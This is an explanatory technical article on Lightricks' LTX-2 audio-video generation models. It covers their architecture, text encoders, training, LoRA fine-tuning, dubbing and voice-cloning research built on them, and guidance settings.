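LTX recommends enhancement for prompts that are short, rough or written for another model, and expects little benefit when a prompt already follows its guide. But the enhancer also makes choices for the user, so someone who needs an exact line of dialogue can check the rewritten prompt or, as LTX's documentation suggests, turn the enhancer off to keep the original wording. In *Prompt Enhancement Produces Unrelated Generations in LTX-2.5 ComfyUI Workflow*, a user of ComfyUI, a popular program for running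 such models on a home computer, reported clips that had nothing to do with the request.

### From a frozen Gemma 3 to a custom Gemma 4

LTX-2.3 kept Gemma 3 but had a text connector four times as large, according to LTX. Farbman promised that the model would more closely follow prompts with several subjects or specific spatial relationships, though he gave no measurements. *LTX-2 / LTX-2.3*, a guide for people who train LoRAs, adds that the new version replaced the single matrix W with separate ones for video and audio, so the two forms of the prompt now differ before they reach the connectors.

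LTX-2.5 replaced the language model with a version of Gemma 4 12B that Lightricks had fine-tuned. The company says the new model keeps track of several characters, camera moves and actions across a long prompt, but again gives no figures. The Hugging Face user makisekurisu-jp asked in *Is the Gemma4‑12B text encoder just the standard model* whether the ordinary Gemma 4 would work in its place, and Lightricks replied that it would not. The rest of the network learned to use the numbers from one particular encoder, and another encoder gives different numbers for the same words.

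According to Hugging Face's guide, Lightricks fine-tuned the new encoder without training it to rewrite prompts, so prompt enhancement now needs another model, the smaller Gemma 4 E2B. The guide strongly recommends using it with LTX-2.5, but users have to switch it on.

LTX-2.5 also has an optional component that uses the output of the two connectors to predict how long the clip should be. It allows time only for what the text describes, so if the woman should look down the road for a moment before she speaks, the prompt has to mention that pause.

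In the discussion about the car and the bear, kabachuha argued that the encoder was still limiting the model and asked for a Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters. Since the encoder runs only once per prompt, the larger one would add little to the generation time. For the same reason, LTX lets ComfyUI users save an encoded prompt and reuse it without loading Gemma again. Another user objected to the larger encoder because home computers have limited memory.

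Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a larger encoder would help, but perhaps less than kabachuha hoped. Moving from the 2-billion to the 9-billion version of Gemma 2 raised the score by 0.070, while using all of Mistral's layers instead of only the last raised it by 0.094. LTX-2 has always used all the layers, so it already has the larger gain.

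## How one network generates picture and sound together

After the text connectors have encoded the prompt, the diffusion transformer generates the picture and sound together. HaCohen and colleagues call it "inherently suboptimal" to generate one first and then the other with a second model, because picture and sound depend on each other.

In the street clip, the woman's lips have to match the sounds of "The last bus has gone." The echo on her voice and the noise of her heel on the pavement have to match the picture, since a glass bus shelter and an open road sound different. If the video comes first, the video model has to generate her mouth movements before there is a voice, and the audio model then has to fit five words to them. An audio model that runs first has to produce the echo and the footstep before the picture contains a shelter or a shoe.

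A similar problem comes up in dubbing, as Chen, Ken Korem and colleagues (2026) explain in *JUST-DUB-IT*. Most of them work at Lightricks, and they built their own dubbing system on LTX-2. Ordinary dubbing software separates the voice from the background, replaces the voice with a translation and mixes the old background back in. If the translated sentence is longer than the original, a dog that barked in reply to the speaker now barks before the speaker has finished.

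"Inherently" is too strong, though. For a video v, a soundtrack a and a prompt c, the rules of probability give

p(v, a | c) = p(v | c) × p(a | v, c)

A video model followed by a model that adds sound would, if both were perfect, produce the same range of clips as a perfect joint model. In practice, training a video model without sound does little to teach it which mouth movements go with which words, and the audio model can't correct the mouth movements in a finished video. A joint model can keep adjusting both picture and sound until denoising ends.

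Joint training also has the drawback of needing clips in which both the picture and the sound are good. Ovi's picture quality fell slightly below that of Wan2.2, the silent model it was built on, and Low and colleagues attributed this to their narrower set of clips with sound. In their tests of video with sound, HaCohen and colleagues compared LTX-2 only with other joint models, so those results do not measure its gain over a good two-stage system.

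### The four operations in a block

The transformer is a stack of 48 blocks, each with one stream for video tokens and one for audio tokens. Before the first block, a learned matrix in each stream expands each token from 128 numbers to 4,096 for video or 2,048 for audio.

Most of the work in a block is attention. Learned matrices turn each token that receives information into a query, q, and each token that supplies information into a key, k, and a value, v. The network compares the query of token i with every key j, and adds up the values according to how well they match:

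output for token i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, where wᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

Here d is the length of the query, and the weights w for each token add up to 1. LTX-2 runs 32 of these comparisons, called heads, in parallel, and each can learn to match on something different.

A block carries out four operations in this order:

1. **Self-attention.** Video tokens draw on other video tokens, and audio tokens on other audio tokens. This helps keep the woman's coat the same red from frame to frame and her voice the same from word to word.
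2. **Text cross-attention.** The queries come from the clip, and the keys and values come from the prompt. Each stream uses its own encoded version of the prompt.
3. **Audio-video cross-attention.** Video tokens draw on audio tokens, and audio tokens draw on video tokens. Learned matrices first convert both to a shared width of 2,048 numbers.
4. **Feed-forward layer.** A small network processes each token separately, using what the token has collected from the others.

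The network adds the result of each operation to the token, so the token keeps its earlier information. It also rescales the numbers between operations to keep them in a stable range. After the last block, each stream reduces each token to 128 numbers again. These numbers are the network's estimate of the direction from the noisy latent to the clean one.

The exchange between picture and sound takes little computation. At 1280 by 704 pixels, the street clip has 14,080 video tokens and about 121 audio tokens. Self-attention in the video stream compares about 198 million pairs of tokens, while each direction of the audio-video exchange compares only 1.7 million. Lightricks can therefore put an exchange in every block without adding much computation. Over 30 denoising steps, the default in Hugging Face's guide, information crosses 1,440 times in each direction.

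### Where the 19 billion parameters are

The LTX-2 paper gives parameter counts of 14 billion and 5 billion in its abstract but 13 billion and 3 billion in its conclusion. The layer sizes in Lightricks' source code, a copy of which is on Hugging Face, are enough to explain the difference.

Each of the 48 self-attention layers in the video stream, for example, has four 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, or about 67 million parameters. The table gives figures in billions and assumes that the feed-forward layers expand each token to four times its width and then shrink it back, as is usual in transformers.

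| Part of the network | Video | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Text cross-attention | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Feed-forward layers | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| **Stream on its own** | **12.9** | **3.2** |
| Audio-video cross-attention | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Noise-level controls and other small parts | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| **Total** | **14.4** | **4.5** |

Both pairs of figures in the paper are therefore right. The pair in the conclusion leaves out the connections between the two streams, while the pair in the abstract includes them, with 4.5 billion rounded up to 5 billion. With connections, the two streams total 18.9 billion parameters, in line with the published 19 billion.

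The connections take up about 2.4 billion parameters, an eighth of the model. They are nearly as large as the whole audio stream, even though the exchange needs little computation.

### How a footstep finds the right frames

Attention by itself doesn't depend on the order of the tokens, so shuffling them would leave every query matching the same keys. LTX-2 therefore uses rotary position embeddings (RoPE) to give the network information about which tokens are close together in time.

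RoPE treats the numbers in a query or key as pairs, and each pair as an arrow on a clock face. It turns each arrow by an angle that depends on the token's position. When the network compares a query with a key, one pair of arrows contributes

|q| |k| cos(α + ω(τₖ − τ_q))

to the score. The angle between the arrows before they were turned is α, which depends on what the two tokens contain. Their positions are τ_q and τₖ, and ω is how fast that pair turns. Only the difference between the positions matters, so the same match works anywhere in the clip. Some pairs turn slowly and distinguish between seconds, while others turn quickly and distinguish between fractions of a second.

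Within the video stream, rotary position embeddings (RoPE) encode each token's position in the frame and its time. When the video and audio streams exchange information, LTX-2 uses only the time, because audio tokens have no position in the frame.

Suppose the woman's heel hits the pavement at 2.0 seconds and again at 3.7 seconds. One audio token, about 0.04 seconds long, covers the first impact. Its query might match video tokens that contain a shoe meeting the ground, but the shoe looks much the same both times, so the position code is needed to distinguish the two steps by time. The eighth of the clip's 16 latent frames covers 1.96 to 2.28 seconds, and its midpoint is 0.12 seconds from the first impact, while the latent frame that contains the second step is about 1.7 seconds away.

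All 880 video tokens in a latent frame have the same position in time, so the position code can direct the audio token to the right moment but not to the shoe. To locate the shoe, the query has to match what the video tokens contain. The values from the matching tokens can then supply details that affect how the step should sound, such as a hard heel or wet stone.

Information also passes from the sound to the picture. Each video token covers eight frames, and eight audio tokens fit into the same time, so the sound can help place the heel's impact in the right frame. Both streams use a time scale in seconds that runs up to 20, the length of the longest clip, so they don't need the same number of tokens.

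HaCohen and colleagues claim that this matches sights to sounds with "sub-frame precision". RoPE can express such small differences, but at 25 frames per second an audio token lasts as long as a whole frame and a video token as long as eight. Any finer timing has to be in the 128 numbers that describe each token. It may well be there, but the paper does not measure how far out of sync the picture and sound end up.

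### How the noise level controls the exchange

At the start of generation, both latents are pure noise, so neither contains information useful for generating the other. Later, the audio is nearly finished and indicates exactly when the woman's lips should close. The network therefore uses adaptive layer normalisation (AdaLN) to adjust the exchange between the latents according to the stage of generation.

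AdaLN takes the noise level t and computes a scale γ and a shift β, which it applies to a token x:

x′ = (1 + γ(t)) × norm(x) + β(t)

In the audio-video exchange, each stream has one scale and shift for its queries and another for its keys and values. This lets the model learn separately how much a stream should take in and how much it should give out at each noise level. A gate, g, then multiplies whatever comes across before the network adds it to the token:

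new token = old token + g × information from the other stream

The gate depends on the noise level of the stream that supplies the information. For example, the gate into the video stream can stay nearly closed while the audio is mostly noise, then open as the audio becomes clearer. HaCohen and colleagues do not publish the gates' learned values, so the trained model may not behave this way.

The paper describes the scale and shift inconsistently. In one passage, they depend on the "hidden states" of the other stream, meaning its content, but in the detailed description they depend on the noise level. The modules in the source code fit the detailed description. A control that depends only on noise treats every token in a stream alike at a given noise level. It can't let speech through to the woman's mouth and block it from the sky behind her, so the attention weights have to do that.

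In LTX-2.3, Lightricks' code adjusts the exchange using a single noise level from the other stream. A version of the Diffusers library instead used the video's own noise levels, one for each of 2,304 tokens. According to the note on the correction, *[LTX-2.3] Fix cross-attn timestep, audio format, update parity-testing skill*, this caused the remaining difference between the library's pictures and those from the reference code.

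LTX-2.3 also added a gate to each attention head, which multiplies the head's output by a number between 0 and 2 computed from the token that receives the information. For a token that shows only sky, the gate could turn down a head that mainly carries speech. LTX-2.5 runs on the same transformer code as LTX-2.3, so the block structure has probably not changed again.

### What the attention maps show

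HaCohen and colleagues published pictures of the audio-video attention weights, with bright areas where the weights are high. In one example, the bright area follows a car through the frame. In another, it moves from one speaker to the other and then covers both when they talk at once. In a close-up of someone speaking, it is on the lips.

These maps are good evidence that the network can find the source of a sound. The position code does not mark where the car is, so the network must have learned to match the sound of a car with the sight of one. The researchers did not have to supply face masks or mark the speaker's mouth.

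But the maps are averages over every head and block, so they do not show which parts of the network do the matching. The video-to-audio maps cover the first third of the denoising steps, and the audio-to-video maps cover the last third. HaCohen and colleagues do not explain this choice or show the middle third. The examples may also be unusually clear.

A high weight also doesn't prove that the information changed the result. To test that, researchers could switch off the exchange in one direction and measure how much worse the lip movements became. Lightricks has switches for this in its code and uses them for guidance, but the paper doesn't include such an experiment. It does report that exaggerating the effect of the exchange during generation improves synchronisation, which suggests that the exchange affects the result.

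LTX-2 doesn't always handle two speakers as well as it does in the example. HaCohen and colleagues list among its limitations that it sometimes gives a line to the wrong character. The time-only position code may be part of the reason. If two people stand at the bus stop, both faces have the same position in time, so the network has to use the prompt and each person's appearance to match the speech to the right mouth.

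Low and colleagues published similar maps for Ovi, in which speech highlights mouths, drumming highlights drums, and animal sounds highlight the body part that makes them. Ovi's streams are built quite differently, so the ability to match sounds to their sources probably comes from cross-attention and training on video with sound, rather than from anything specific to LTX-2.

### Ovi's two equal streams

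Ovi's video stream began as the 5-billion-parameter version of Wan2.2, and Low and colleagues trained an audio stream with the same structure from scratch. They then connected the two streams in every block.

| | LTX-2 | Ovi |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks in each stream | 48 | 30 |
| Width of a video token | 4,096 | 3,072 |
| Width of an audio token | 2,048 | 3,072 |
| Versions of the encoded prompt | One for each stream | One for both |
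| Position in time | In seconds | Audio positions scaled to match video |

Low and colleagues had good reasons to keep Ovi's two streams equal. In the earlier UniVerse-1, the video and music networks had different depths. Its developers had to insert extra blocks into the shallower network, convert the information passing between the two, and add a training penalty to keep the quality from falling. Ovi needs none of this because its streams are equal. LTX-2 avoids the main difficulty by making its streams different in width but equal in depth, so every video block still has an audio block to exchange information with.

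Ovi also needed a different solution to the timing problem. A five-second clip has 31 latent video frames and 157 audio tokens, so a footstep at 2.0 seconds falls at about position 62 in the audio but position 12 in the video. Without a correction, the position codes would not line up. Low and colleagues multiply the audio positions by 31/157, or about 0.197, which turns 62 into 12.

HaCohen and colleagues argue that Ovi's approach wastes capacity, because sound is simpler than video and doesn't need an equally large network. They credit LTX-2's narrower audio stream with making the model faster than Ovi. If the audio stream were as wide as the video stream, LTX-2 would have nearly 10 billion more parameters, which would take up about 19 GB of memory at two bytes each.

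But it can't save much time. In the street clip, fewer than one token in a hundred is audio, so the audio stream does well under 1% of the computation. Ovi's audio stream also handles only 157 tokens, compared with many thousands in its video stream. If LTX-2 is faster, most of the difference must have another cause, such as its stronger video compression.

It is also unclear whether a smaller audio stream is enough for good sound. Speech needs exact words, a steady voice and natural timing, and Low and colleagues gave audio as many parameters as video. Their model and LTX-2 also differ in training data, text encoders and audio compression, so comparing their finished clips can't show which division of parameters is better.

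### Sound for a finished video, and video for finished sound

When a user supplies a finished video or soundtrack, the software keeps that latent free of noise, and the network denoises only the other latent. If the user supplies a recording of the woman's line, the video tokens draw on the recorded speech at every step, so her mouth can follow the words from the start.

When LTX-2 adds sound to a silent clip, the video tokens that contain the shoe at 2.0 seconds are already complete, so the model can use them to generate a footstep in the audio token for that moment.

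The noise-level controls let the same network generate one stream from a clean version of the other. The clean stream has a noise level of zero, so the gate can let its information through even at the first step, when the other stream is still pure noise. Ovi's training prepared it less well for such tasks, because Low and colleagues always trained both of its streams at the same noise level.

Lightricks lists both audio-to-video and video-to-audio among the uses of LTX-2. Its code repository includes a program for generating video from an audio recording, but lists no separate one for adding sound to a video. Another program, Retake, replaces part of an existing clip. This works because each token can have its own noise level, so the software can, for example, turn two seconds of the clip into noise and leave the rest unchanged.

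When either the picture or the sound is fixed, though, the network can change only the other. If the woman's line comes from a dry studio recording, the network can match her lips to it but can't add the echo of the bus shelter. HaCohen and colleagues criticise this same one-way dependence in two-stage systems, although a jointly trained network may still do better than two separate models.

Chen and colleagues used LTX-2 to replace speech in existing clips. They turned the speaker's lips and voice into noise and had the network generate new ones, but the new lips tended to repeat the old movements. Each video token contains some information about the pixels around its block, so the tokens for the jaw and cheeks still held traces of the original speech. To remove these traces, they compared the latents of the clip with and without the lips and replaced every token that differed.

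Their finished system keeps the original clip as a reference while it generates the dubbed one. The two clips have the same position codes, so each new frame lines up with the original one. But a new audio token at 2.0 seconds could then draw on the original lips as easily as on the new ones. Chen and colleagues blocked those connections by setting their attention scores to minus infinity, which makes the weights zero. The new voice and new picture can then draw on each other but not on each other's originals. Each still draws on its own original to keep the speaker's voice and face the same.

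## Training data, training and fine-tuning

Lightricks trained the 19-billion-parameter LTX-2 on captioned clips. It has not released the clips or the original training code, but it has released a program for fine-tuning the model.

### Flow matching

The training method is flow matching. In the blend of clean latent and noise, zₜ = (1 − t) z₀ + t ε, every number moves in a straight line from its clean value to its noise value as t goes from 0 to 1. Its velocity along the line is ε − z₀, and the network estimates this velocity from the blend, the noise level and the encoded caption, c. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the average squared error:

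L = average of ‖v(zₜ, t, c) − (ε − z₀)‖²

For example, one number in the latent of the woman at the bus stop has a clean value of 2.0 and a noise value of −1.0. At t = 0.25, the blend is 0.75 × 2.0 + 0.25 × (−1.0) = 1.25. The true velocity is −1.0 − 2.0 = −3.0. If the network estimates −2.6, the squared error is 0.4² = 0.16, and training changes the parameters slightly to reduce the error.

The velocity points towards the noise, so generation subtracts it. From 1.25, the true velocity leads back to 1.25 − 0.25 × (−3.0) = 2.0, and the network's estimate leads to 1.9.

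The network usually can't predict the velocity exactly, because many different clips could have produced the same blend. The estimate with the lowest squared error is the average of the velocities for all those clips. Close to pure noise, this averages over very different scenes, so a single large step would produce a blur. Generation therefore takes many smaller steps, and the range of possible scenes narrows after each one.

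For LTX-Video, HaCohen and colleagues picked high noise levels more often than low ones, especially for clips with many tokens. They did this because neighbouring parts of a large picture look alike, so the network can average out moderate noise too easily. They also kept the extreme noise levels from becoming too rare.

Lightricks trained the model on many picture sizes and durations at once, and treated photographs as one more size. It resized the clips to have about the same number of tokens, then dropped up to 20% of the tokens at random to make the numbers equal. The model also worked well at sizes that were not in its training data. To teach the model to start from a user's picture, Lightricks sometimes left the first frame almost free of noise during training, and the model learned to continue from that frame.

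### Adding sound to a trained video model

HaCohen and colleagues added the audio stream to a trained video model, so they did not have to repeat the video training, which probably took the most compute. They call the next stage "progressive joint training" but give no schedule. At first, they may have trained the audio stream alone, as was done for Ovi, or frozen the video stream while training the new parts.

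Lightricks also doesn't explain how it balanced the two streams in the loss. If every token counted equally, sound would make up less than 1% of the loss for the street clip, and training would do little to correct errors in the woman's words. Lightricks probably averaged the error separately for each stream, or gave sound extra weight.

### Clips and captions

HaCohen and colleagues trained LTX-2 on the part of LTX-Video's dataset in which the sound was "significant and informative". They do not give the size of this subset, but in Google Cloud's *Lightricks’ LTXV*, Ofir Bibi, Lightricks' vice-president of research, says the first LTX-Video model was trained on "hundreds of millions of videos".

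Lightricks filtered that dataset for visual appeal. According to the LTX-Video paper, people compared tens of thousands of pairs of images and chose the better-looking one in each. The images in each pair had similar subjects, so that subject matter would not decide the choice. Lightricks trained a network to predict these choices and removed everything that it scored below a threshold. The company also cropped out black bars and removed clips with little movement. After the main training, it fine-tuned LTX-Video on the most attractive clips. If LTX-2 went through the same process, this may help explain why plain prompts tend to give polished pictures.

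LTX-Video's captions described only the picture, so Lightricks built a new captioning system for LTX-2. Its captions cover music, background noise and dialogue, including who is speaking, as well as camera work and action. HaCohen and colleagues do not report how accurate the captions are. Errors matter most in dialogue, because a wrong transcript teaches the model to connect a word with the wrong sounds.

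### How much of the data was licensed

Lightricks has licensed some of its training data. Shutterstock, which sells stock pictures and video, announced that Lightricks would use Shutterstock's HD and 4K video for its next model update under a "research license". According to AI News' *Open source AI video from Lightricks offers 4K sound and faster rendering*, the 13-billion-parameter LTX-Video was trained on licensed data from Getty and Shutterstock, which greatly reduced copyright problems with its output.

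Lightricks' licensing deals are good evidence that LTX-2's training data included some licensed video, but not that all of it was licensed. The clips came from the dataset used for LTX-Video, which the LTX-Video paper describes as "publicly available data, supplemented with licensed material". "Publicly available" means that people can get at the material, not that its owners agreed to its use in training. The dataset may have changed before Lightricks used it for LTX-2, and the company has not published the licensed share or a list of sources.

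### Training hardware and cost

Lightricks trains on TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning, which it rents through Google Cloud. *How Lightricks trains video diffusion models at scale with JAX on TPU* (Bitterman and HaCohen, 2025) describes the problems the company had with its training software when it moved from its first model to the one with 13 billion parameters. The software used PyTorch, the most common framework for such work, with an add-on for TPUs. Training steps took too long, and several ways of dividing the model among the chips didn't work.

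The team stopped development and rewrote all of its training code in JAX, a Google framework. It tested the new code against the old to catch mistakes, and engineers could use one cheap processor to check how the model would be divided across a large group of TPUs before paying for them. Bitterman and HaCohen report 40% more training steps per day and runs on thousands of TPU cores. Google published their account to promote its products, and the two do not mention LTX-2 by name. But LTX-2 was developed from a 13-billion-parameter video model, so its training probably used the same system.

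Lightricks has not disclosed how many steps it trained LTX-2 for, how many chips it used or for how long, or what the training cost. Farbman's estimate of $50 million a year covers all of the company's training, not just LTX-2.

Lightricks also says little about what happens between the main training and a release. For LTX-2.5 it published a second set of weights, which Lightricks' *LTX-2.5 Pre-Trained* describes as the model before "supervised fine-tuning and other post-training". Supervised fine-tuning is further training on selected examples. Lightricks recommends the ordinary version for making videos and the earlier one for researchers who want to build a specialised model, because the earlier one has not yet been adjusted to produce what Lightricks considers a good clip.

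### How a LoRA changes the model

Users can train LTX-2 further on examples to get the same actor in every clip or a particular style of animation. Changing all 19 billion parameters takes four to eight H100s with 80 GB of memory each, according to LTX's *Training Modes*, and produces another file of tens of gigabytes. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, uses much less computing power and storage.

A LoRA leaves each original matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B. For an input x, the layer now gives

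output = Wx + s × B(Ax)

A reduces x to a short list of r numbers, and B expands the list back to full width. The length r is the rank, and s is a strength that the user can adjust. B normally starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as before until training changes B.

Most of the attention matrices in LTX-2's video stream are 4,096 by 4,096, with 16.8 million parameters each. At rank 32, the LoRA's two matrices, A and B, together have 2 × 4,096 × 32 = 262,144 parameters, or 1.6% as many. The LoRA needs fewer parameters because it can change the original matrix's output in only 32 independent directions, however large that matrix is. That is usually enough for a face or a style, which needs a small adjustment to what the model can already do.

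A rank-32 LoRA applied to every attention layer in both streams has about 214 million parameters and takes up about 430 MB, consistent with the "few hundred megabytes" given in LTX's *How To Train A LoRA For Video Generation*. Users can load several LoRAs at once, such as one for the actor and one for the style.

LTX recommends adapting the layers that connect the video and audio streams whenever training involves both picture and sound. A LoRA for an actor's face and voice, for example, should include these layers so that the new voice matches the mouth movements.

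### In-context LoRA

An ordinary LoRA learns one fixed thing, such as a face. An in-context LoRA learns an operation that it can apply to any clip the user supplies, such as colouring black-and-white film. Training it takes pairs of clips, one from before the operation and one from after, and works like this:

1. The VAE encodes both clips. The "before" clip is the reference and the "after" clip is the target.
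2. The trainer adds noise to the target but leaves the reference clean.
3. It joins the two sets of tokens into one sequence, so self-attention lets the target tokens draw on the reference.
4. The network estimates the velocity, but only the target tokens count towards the loss.
5. Training changes the LoRA and leaves the rest of the model frozen.

The network can reduce its error by copying what the two clips share and learning how they differ. After training, the user supplies a new reference and the model generates the target from pure noise.

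The reference makes generation slower. A reference the same size as the street clip doubles the token count from 14,080 to 28,160, so self-attention takes about four times as much computation. The trainer also accepts smaller references. At half the width and height, the reference adds only 3,520 tokens, and self-attention takes about 1.6 times as much computation as without a reference. A smaller reference works well for a sketch of someone's pose, which has little fine detail to lose.

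HaCohen and colleagues published both types of adapter with their code. Seven ordinary LoRAs control the camera, for example by moving it towards the subject or holding it still. In-context LoRAs copy a pose, make objects follow a drawn path or add detail to a clip.

### What the released trainer does

The trainer can split long footage into scenes and write captions with another AI model. It then encodes every clip and caption once and saves the results. Encoded captions work only with the language model that encoded them. LTX's *Quick Start* warns that anyone moving from LTX-2.3 to LTX-2.5 must encode their captions again.

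The standard settings require a graphics card with 80 GB of memory. A reduced version, which stores the frozen weights in 8 bits, fits on a 32 GB card such as the RTX 5090. The trainer runs only on Linux.

The training tool at first offered two ready-made tasks, generating video from text and turning one video into another. LTX later replaced these with a system in which the user chooses whether to generate the picture or hold it fixed, and makes the same choice separately for the sound. For example, if the picture is fixed and the sound is generated, the LoRA learns to add sound effects. The new version also works with an AI assistant that captions the clips, picks the settings and starts the training, pausing for the user's approval.

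LTX describes the trainer as the same toolkit it uses for its production models. This seems to conflict with Bitterman and HaCohen's account that they had moved to JAX on TPUs, because the trainer uses PyTorch on NVIDIA cards. The company may use the trainer for the later stages of training. People who prefer other software can use NVIDIA's *LTX-2.3* recipes, which cover LoRAs and full fine-tuning with sound.

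In its January model card, Lightricks wrote that training for a motion, style or likeness, including a voice, "can take less than an hour in many settings". It didn't specify the graphics card or the number of clips. fal, which rents out AI models online, gives similar times in its *LTX-2 Video Trainer User Guide*. It recommends 10 to 50 clips and quotes 20 to 40 minutes, with a price of about $9.60 for the default 2,000 steps. fal sells the service, but customers would soon notice if its times were badly wrong. Neither company's estimate includes the time needed to collect good clips.

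Adapters for harder tasks take longer to train. *LTX-Video 2.3 22B — IC-LoRA* describes an adapter that copies the camera movement from a reference clip. Its developer trained it on 343 pairs of clips for 14,000 steps, seven times fal's default, using a graphics card with 96 GB of memory.

### JUST-DUB-IT: training a dubbing system on generated clips

Chen and colleagues built their dubbing system as an in-context LoRA, with the original clip as the reference. Training it required pairs of clips in which the same person says the same thing in two languages with identical movements. No such recordings exist, so the researchers used LTX-2 to generate the pairs.

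First, they generated clips in which someone switches language halfway, for example from French to English. They cut each clip at the switch, then had LTX-2 replace the lips and voice in the French half with English ones. This gave them a French and an English version of the same few seconds. The original English half served as an example of the person's voice in English. Without an example, the voice began to sound like someone else's. When they used the French speech as the example instead, the English had a French rhythm.

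Different sounds can also have similar lip shapes, so a model trained on such pairs may learn to copy the old lip movements. Chen and colleagues therefore made extra versions in which the person recites random letters, and put those lip movements in the reference clips so that copying them would give obviously wrong results.

The LoRA was trained at rank 128 for 2,000 steps. The learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the parameters, was 20 times lower for sound than for video to keep the audio stream from memorising the small dataset.

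The harder test had 50 clips, half from films such as *The Godfather* and half generated. They included faces in profile, covered mouths and cartoon characters. JUST-DUB-IT produced a video for every clip. Two systems that repaint only the mouth, LatentSync and MuseTalk, failed on 20% and 26% of the clips, typically because they could not find a face. The next table compares JUST-DUB-IT's speech with that of two voice-cloning systems on the same test. Word errors are the wrong, missing or extra words counted by a speech recogniser, as a share of the script.

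| System | Error in length | Voice similarity | Word errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice | 1.96 seconds | 0.617 | 15.7% |
| OpenVoice | 1.99 seconds | 0.361 | 6.3% |
| JUST-DUB-IT | 0.05 seconds | 0.558 | 27.4% |

JUST-DUB-IT fits the speech to the scene almost perfectly, because it generates both together in a clip of fixed length. But it gets more than a quarter of the words wrong. Chen and colleagues call this "competitive", which overstates the result, and attribute the errors to the limits of LTX-2. Some of the errors may come from the speech recogniser, since JUST-DUB-IT keeps the background noise, while the voice-cloning systems produce clean speech.

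Even so, 25 viewers who compared dubbed versions of 18 clips preferred JUST-DUB-IT overall to both LatentSync and the commercial service HeyGen. Without the LoRA, LTX-2 mostly reproduced the original speech, and the word error rate was 98%. Without the random-letter clips, the rate was 52%.

### ID-LoRA: a face and voice in a new scene

Dahan, Yanuka and colleagues (2026), in *ID-LoRA*, set out to put a person in a new scene, whereas dubbing keeps the original one. Their method uses a picture for the first frame, a short recording of the person's voice and a prompt. The user does not have to train anything for each new person, which makes consent a more pressing question.

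The picture works as an ordinary first frame, and the recording joins the audio stream as an in-context reference. Unlike the original clip in dubbing, a voice sample recorded at another time does not line up with the new clip, so the two should not share position codes. Dahan and colleagues gave the sample negative times, so a four-second sample would run from −4 to 0 seconds and the new clip would start at 0. With ordinary positions, the model had trouble separating the two, and word errors rose from 11% to 25%.

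The researchers also removed background noise from the training recordings so that the LoRA would learn the voice without the sounds around it. The prompt can then specify a different background, such as a jackhammer near someone whose voice was recorded in a quiet studio. During generation, they compare predictions made with and without the voice sample and exaggerate the difference, which brings the generated voice closer to the original.

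Dahan and colleagues trained ID-LoRA on about 3,000 pairs of clips for 6,000 steps on a single H100. The main test had 35 clips of eight people, with each voice sample taken from a different video. They compared ID-LoRA with Kling 2.6 Pro, a commercial model that generates video and a cloned voice together, and with systems that clone the voice first and then add a video from Wan2.2.

| System | Voice similarity | Word errors |
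|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice 3.0 + Wan2.2 | 0.391 | 36.2% |
| ElevenLabs + Wan2.2 | 0.357 | 15.4% |
| Kling 2.6 Pro | 0.385 | 12.1% |
| ID-LoRA | 0.477 | 11.3% |

Eight human judges also found ID-LoRA's voice closer to the original in 73% of comparisons with Kling, and Kling's closer in 20%. That is a small group, but a second test with 41 other people gave similar results. In that test, a version of ID-LoRA trained on a different collection of videos scored 0.595 for voice similarity, almost the same as the 0.599 scored by the version trained on the collection used in the test. This suggests that the LoRA learned to copy voices in general.

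Dahan and colleagues also replaced Wan2.2 with LTX-2 in the two-stage systems, so that every system used the same video model. On the main test, the best of these scored 0.409 for voice similarity, well below ID-LoRA, and the lip movements in its videos matched the speech less well. This result provides some of the evidence for joint generation that the LTX-2 paper lacks. The comparison is imperfect, though, because they trained ID-LoRA for this task but did not train the two-stage systems for it.

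ID-LoRA's advantage over Kling was much smaller for sounds that come from actions, such as strumming a guitar or dropping a box. Judges rated how well the sound matched the action from 1 to 5, giving ID-LoRA an average of 3.05 and Kling 2.90. They rated 15% of ID-LoRA's clips and 23% of Kling's "Bad", the lowest rating.

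## From noise to a finished clip: guidance, steps and resolution

At each denoising step, the trained network only estimates which way to move the noisy latents. The software that runs it sets how closely the clip should follow the prompt, the number of steps and the working resolution.

### Guidance

A diffusion model that uses only its plain estimate tends to follow the prompt loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance (CFG), which runs the network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without it. The difference between the two predictions is what the prompt contributes, such as the red of the woman's coat, and CFG amplifies that difference.

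HaCohen and colleagues add a second comparison, between predictions made with and without the exchange between picture and sound. Take a stream with latent x, encoded prompt c and information m from the other stream. The guided prediction is

M̂ = M(x, c, m) + s_t [M(x, c, m) − M(x, ∅, m)] + s_m [M(x, c, m) − M(x, c, ∅)]

where ∅ marks whatever the network has to do without. The text strength, s_t, sets how far to exaggerate the effect of the prompt, and the cross-modal strength, s_m, does the same for the other stream.

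For example, suppose the network's full prediction for one number in the video latent is 1.0. Without the prompt it is 0.8, and without the audio stream it is 0.9. With both strengths at 3, the result is

1.0 + 3 × (1.0 − 0.8) + 3 × (1.0 − 0.9) = 1.9

HaCohen and colleagues set both guidance strengths to 3 for video. For audio, they set text guidance to 7 and guidance from the video stream to 3. They don't explain the higher text setting, but it makes sense for speech, where the model has to produce the exact words of the prompt.

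The LTX-2 paper reports that raising s_m improved the timing between picture and sound and matched their content better, but it gives no measurements. LTX advises users to balance synchronisation against natural motion, so a high setting evidently can make motion less natural. For example, the woman's lips might follow every syllable while her face looks stiff.

The formula requires three evaluations of the network per step: one full, one without the prompt, and one without the exchange between audio and video. Each evaluation predicts both streams, so video and audio can share the same three evaluations. To leave out the exchange, the software switches off audio-video cross-attention in both directions.

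In practice, the evaluation "without the prompt" usually uses a negative prompt, which describes what the user doesn't want. The one in Hugging Face's guide includes "shaky", "fused fingers" and "bad anatomy". Guidance then moves the clip towards the woman at the bus stop and away from those faults.

### Why a setting of 3 may mean 2

Software doesn't always count guidance strength as the formula does. Hugging Face's *Guiders* describes two conventions. If p is the prediction with the prompt and u the one without it, the original convention is p + s(p − u), so s = 0 means no guidance. Hugging Face's own is u + w(p − u), which is the same as

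p + (w − 1)(p − u)

Here w = 1 means no guidance, and a setting of 3 has the same effect as 2 in the original formula.

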